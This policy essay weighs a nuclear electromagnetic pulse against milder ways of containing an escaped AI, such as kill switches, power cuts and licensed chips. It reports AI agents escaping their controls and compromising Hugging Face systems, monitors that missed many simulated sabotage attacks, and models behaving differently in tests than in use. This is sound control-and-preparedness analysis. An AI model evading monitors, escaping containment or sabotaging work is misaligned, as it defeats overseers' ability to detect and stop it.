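An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, so authorisation depends on whether the president is willing to give it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts the ways of containing an AI into three classes by severity. The mildest measures affect no more than a single data centre. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. The most severe measures shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, over a wide area, even if this causes catastrophic harm to bystanders. The paper mentions HEMP only in a footnote, as a possible way to cause such a shutdown.

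For that class, Gruetzemacher wants approval at the highest political level and extremely high confidence that the threat is real. As a rule of thumb, he suggests using a class of measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause.

The rule is sensible, but it makes approval hard to get in time. A drastic measure has its best chance early, when the AI has few copies, but the evidence is then too thin for any leader to approve a nuclear explosion. By the time the evidence is strong enough, the AI may have had weeks to spread. This is less of a problem for milder measures, because a leader can order them on weaker evidence.

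In the same footnote, Gruetzemacher raises the possibility of shutting infrastructure down by default if nobody can reach the people who control it, though not specifically with nuclear weapons. Using nuclear weapons this way would be a terrible idea, since a broken telephone link could then lead to a launch.

### Less destructive measures

The table compares HEMP with the main alternatives. The entries are rough judgements, based on the technology and laws of late 2026.

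| Measure | Known effect | Rehearsal | Selectivity | Speed | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEMP | Blackout likely, damage to servers uncertain | Only the decision | Very poor | Fast once ordered, slow to decide | Only in an extreme emergency |
| Company shutdown procedures | Good, on the company's own machines | Easy | Good | Fast, if monitoring catches the problem | Likely |
| Cutting power to known data centres | Fairly good, apart from backup generators | Possible, one site at a time | Fair | Too slow under present American law | Likely, if the law allowed it |
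| Wide internet shutdown | Uncertain | Only in part | Poor | Doubtful | Doubtful, and many countries would have to agree |
| AI tools sent against the rogue AI | Unknown | Possible on closed networks | Possibly good | Unknown | Possible |
| Strikes on data centres | Good for the building, poor for copies elsewhere | Partly | Fair | Fast, where the site is known | Likely in a war, doubtful otherwise |
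| Licensed chips | Good, if nobody can get round the licence | Easy | Good | Fast, but years away from wide use | Likely, if countries agree beforehand |

AI companies' own procedures come closest to meeting all five conditions, while the AI is still on the company's machines. According to Axios, OpenAI overhauled its procedure after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor reads the reasoning agents write out as they work and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

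Stopping by default is a good feature in a backstop because the outcome is still safe if the team is confused or hesitates. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design an alarm for a past attack than for a future one.

Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitoring detects sabotage. Axios describes a test from the company's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks and 10 monitoring trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. If every attack went through all ten trials, the monitoring caught between 23% and 47% of the 400 runs. The company's figure of 50% therefore seems to be the share of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once. These attacks were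 specially designed, so clumsier misbehaviour might be easier to detect. But a shutdown procedure triggered only by monitoring would fail whenever the monitoring missed an attack.

Some politicians want to make shutdown switches compulsory. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also wants a kill switch for the most advanced models and has called for an expert panel to develop new safety measures (Chen, *California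 governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, 2026).

These plans cover authorisation, but not yet in enough detail. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from a website on AI risk management, makes a similar criticism of three recent proposals in California and Congress, none of which had become law by 23 November.

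Cutting the power to a known data centre would also interrupt service for its other customers, but officials could reverse the decision the same day. Legislators could remove the legal delays, staff could turn off the backup generators, and operators could practise at one site at a time. A more basic limit may be how far the AI has already spread. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that had got beyond one data centre would probably have reached far more than two or three, so there may be only a short period when cutting power to a handful of sites is the right response.

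A wide internet shutdown would reach further, but Vermeer found every version very difficult. Thousands of organisations run the internet, with many overlapping routes, and he considered it physically impossible to disconnect all of them quickly enough to help. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial disruption might still hamper an AI, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading. Even a partial disruption could do severe economic harm and would hinder the people tracing the AI's copies.

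Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than the other options he examined, but still highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and remove its copies. A tool that can beat a rogue AI might need as much freedom to act as the rogue AI has, and its makers could then lose control of it too. But a government could give the tool whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever machines it could get. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be most useful after people had contained the AI and needed to find its remaining copies before restoring services.

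### Strikes, deterrence and licensed chips

The 2026 attacks showed that drones can disable a large data centre, and that owners who keep copies elsewhere can recover. A strike would therefore do little against an AI that had already copied itself to computers at other sites.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse makes more sense as a threat against a government that is still building a dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a similar form of deterrence in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would hold back from a reckless bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project, if necessary by attacking its data centres.

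Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that such a standoff would stay stable. Each country must be able to see what the others are building and to sabotage it. Both are probably fairly easy while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security at the AI projects would also have to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI while remaining weak enough for rival governments to get through.

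*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who hasn't heard of it. The paper also predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. MAIM could still reduce the chance that somebody builds a rogue AI, but it depends on deterring human leaders and would do little to stop an AI that has already escaped their control.

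Chip licensing would restrict the AI's hardware without destroying it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attempts to bypass the licence. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to ensure that all those chips had the mechanism.

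A licence that expires by itself is useful because the chip stops working if the issuing authority stops renewing it. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for automatic shutdowns in general, saying that a system should end up disconnected if its shutdown mechanism breaks. The drawback is that chips already in use would lack the licensing mechanism, and replacing them would take years.

### Whether premise 5 holds

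Premise 5 is false for an AI on known machines, since the owner or a government could stop those machines with far less harm. The premise is harder to refute for an AI that has spread widely, because none of the alternatives would reliably reach every copy. A supporter can also point out that a pulse could be used without locating the machines or getting their owners to cooperate.

The best-supported effect of a pulse is a regional blackout, and grid operators can cause a blackout without a nuclear weapon. They could choose the area, warn hospitals and keep the equipment intact, which would let them restore power sooner. A deliberate blackout would still be a disaster, in Gruetzemacher's most severe class. But it would have most of the effects a pulse can be expected to have, with less lasting damage and little risk of nuclear war.

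A pulse would therefore offer something extra mainly in countries whose governments refused to cut their own power, where it would be a nuclear attack on an unwilling state. So premise 5 could be true only in the countries where premise 4 is weakest.

### The case for keeping HEMP on the list

Vermeer treats HEMP as the final layer of a broader strategy. In his example, AI tools would attack the rogue AI first, and an internet shutdown would then limit its ability to spread and coordinate. HEMP would be used only if both had failed and humanity was still in danger. He argues that combining measures would constrain an AI better than any single one, but warns that even the combination might not be enough.

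The arithmetic of layers looks attractive. If three measures each had a 30% chance of success and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.66, or 66%.

But the layers would not fail independently. An AI that had survived the AI tools and the internet shutdown would probably be capable and widespread, and a pulse is least likely to stop that kind of AI. The pulse would also disable some of the data centres that the tools ran on, so officials would have trouble going back to an earlier layer.

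A defender of the option can reply that by then the earlier measures would not be worth going back to. That is fair if those measures have failed for good, but officials in a crisis might find it hard to tell a failed measure from a slow one.

People who worry most about extinction have a different argument. Extinction would be so bad, they may say, that even a 1% chance of preventing it would justify an enormous cost. Suppose officials think that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving a rogue AI without a pulse and an 11% chance with one, and that the blackout would kill a tenth of all people. The share of people they should expect to survive is 10% without the pulse, and with it

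0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099, or 9.9%.

On these numbers, the pulse slightly reduces the expected number of survivors. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would still choose it, because it raises the chance that humanity survives from 10% to 11%.

But anyone who counts a small chance of rescue also has to count small chances of making things worse, so the extra percentage point has to be a net gain after allowing for the risk of nuclear war and the damage to people's own defences. Nobody can estimate these chances to within one percentage point, so nobody knows whether the net effect is a gain or a loss.

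The best reply is that officials might face near-certain extinction. If they had no chance of surviving without a pulse, even a tiny chance with one would be better, and the fear of nuclear war would lose most of its force. Keeping HEMP as an absolute last resort is therefore not absurd. But officials would have to be almost certain of their own doom while knowing very little about the AI. In the second half of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants did not know what the AI wanted and, Smith and colleagues report, asked to understand its motives better so that they could try to communicate with it.

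The case for examining the idea before a crisis is stronger, since people under pressure will think of it anyway, as the participants in that exercise did within two hours. An official who had read Vermeer's paper would know what to ask a colleague who suggested a pulse. Research could also answer some of the open questions about servers and power stations, and the answers would help protect hospitals and the grid even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

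Studying the idea is different from preparing to carry it out. A government with detailed plans to produce a HEMP over other countries would have plans for a nuclear attack. If those countries found out, they would have little reason to believe that the plans were only for use against AIs.

A supporter could still answer that the harm a pulse would do to people can be reduced. Gruetzemacher argues that countries should prepare for the harm from drastic containment measures, especially to food, medicine and power. Leaders who expected the harm to be manageable would be more willing to act. The threat would then be more believable to an AI considering whether to seize control, and might deter it.

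This is a good argument for storing food and medicine, which would help people without helping the AI, but a weaker one for a pulse. Protecting the grid against HEMP would also protect the power supply of the AI's servers, which would undermine the proposal. A deterrent also has to be believable, and a capable AI could read the published doubts about HEMP as easily as a person could. Most of the preparations would be just as useful in a long blackout from a solar storm, and a country could make them without planning a pulse.

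### How a last resort could distort planning

It might seem to cost nothing to keep an unlikely option on a list. The cost comes from the other decisions people make because they think the option is there. The risk that remains after a backstop is

remaining risk = chance of losing control × chance that the backstop fails.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. If officials believe that their backstop works 90% of the time, they will put the remaining risk at

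1% × 0.10 = 0.1%.

If it really works 3% of the time, the remaining risk is

1% × 0.97 = 0.97%,

or almost ten times what they believe. These figures are invented, but 3% isn't absurdly low. The argument for a pulse needs four conditions to hold, and someone who gave each a 42% chance, taking the earlier ones as given, would arrive at about 3% for the whole.

If the backstop had a 3% chance of working, officials who wanted a remaining risk of 0.1% would have to cut the chance of losing control from 1% to about 0.103%. Because of their mistaken estimate, they would think this nearly tenfold improvement in prevention was unnecessary.

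A weak backstop could even leave people worse off than having none. If the chance of losing control rose from 1% to 1.031%, the remaining risk would be

1.031% × 0.97 = 1.0%,

and the whole benefit of the backstop would be gone. A company that skipped some of its safety testing because it trusted the backstop could easily add more risk than that. The calculation is also too kind to HEMP, because it leaves out the people whom the pulse itself would kill.

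There is little public evidence that anyone relies on HEMP in this way. Vermeer doubts that it is viable, Gruetzemacher mentions it in part of a footnote, and participants in the exercise raised it while brainstorming. A secret military plan would not be public, but nothing in these discussions suggests that a company or government has relaxed its precautions because it expects a pulse to stop a misaligned AI.

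The worry applies better to the wider belief that people will always be able to switch an AI off. Axios quotes President Trump as saying of robots that we "always have something to stop them". One remark is weak evidence about policy, but it shows that the belief exists at the highest level of government. The term "kill switch" may encourage this belief. Feldgoise and colleagues compare kill switches to refinery shutdowns, which work partly because the dangerous process stays inside the plant. A kill switch at an AI company gives similar protection only while the AI stays on machines the company controls.

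It would be hard to prove that this belief has reduced spending on prevention, since budgets change for many reasons. The 2026 debate over kill switches may instead have drawn more attention to safety as a whole. The claim that backstops distort planning is therefore plausible but not established.

Planners who learn that HEMP would probably fail might also make the opposite mistake, deciding that nothing else would work either and giving up on preparing. According to Gruetzemacher, there is so little work on managing a loss of control partly because people assume it would be impossible.

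### What RAND recommends instead

RAND's work on AI loss of control focuses mostly on detecting it early and deciding beforehand who should do what. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no shared way of analysing the danger and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on testing before release and monitoring by developers, with little checking by outsiders. An AI might also behave differently in a test than in actual use.

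Their recommendations, published in July 2025, would help with several of the five conditions.

| Stage | What Somani and colleagues recommend | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A shared definition of loss of control, better tests, and tracking of computing resources | Gives people more time to act |
| Escalation | Clear company procedures with regular training exercises, and protection for employees who report problems. Governments should also consider compulsory reporting | Makes rehearsal routine and brings warnings to people who can authorise a response |
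| Containment | Fast and flexible measures, more research on containment, and stronger security for the AI's weights | Improves speed and makes it harder for copies to spread in the first place |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the kind of escalation procedure they wanted, though it covers only one company. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. A plan whose first step is a drastic response therefore probably starts too late.

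Vermeer reached a compatible conclusion in November 2025, after examining the most drastic measures. He suggests that if governments negotiated before a crisis, they could respond quickly at local, regional and national levels and do much less damage than a single global measure would. He puts prevention first and also calls for research on other technical options.

Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines, and they wanted to know which robots, vehicles and control systems they could turn off without stopping everything else. Selective shutdowns would require an inventory of the machines and agreements with the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones. Some thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. In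 two of the runs, participants also raised concerns about security and civil rights, since a government that can turn off many private machines could misuse that power.

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers are a good place to start because they would face little political opposition. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency moves outside safe limits. He would use circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Stopping a deliberate adversary would require a planned series of stronger measures, and people would have to keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

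Barnett and Scher want countries to build a more ambitious "Off Switch", made up of the technology, laws and institutions they need to halt dangerous AI development together. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who oppose one should want the ability to impose it. China might be open to some joint preparation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the national emergency plan China released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

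Most of these proposals are still general, and few have had a realistic test. Neither they nor HEMP can dependably remove an AI that has already spread around the world and no longer needs people. The proposals are meant to work earlier, while the AI still runs on machines that somebody can find and turn off. A company or government could test that ability during normal operations by shutting down part of a data centre and timing how long it takes.
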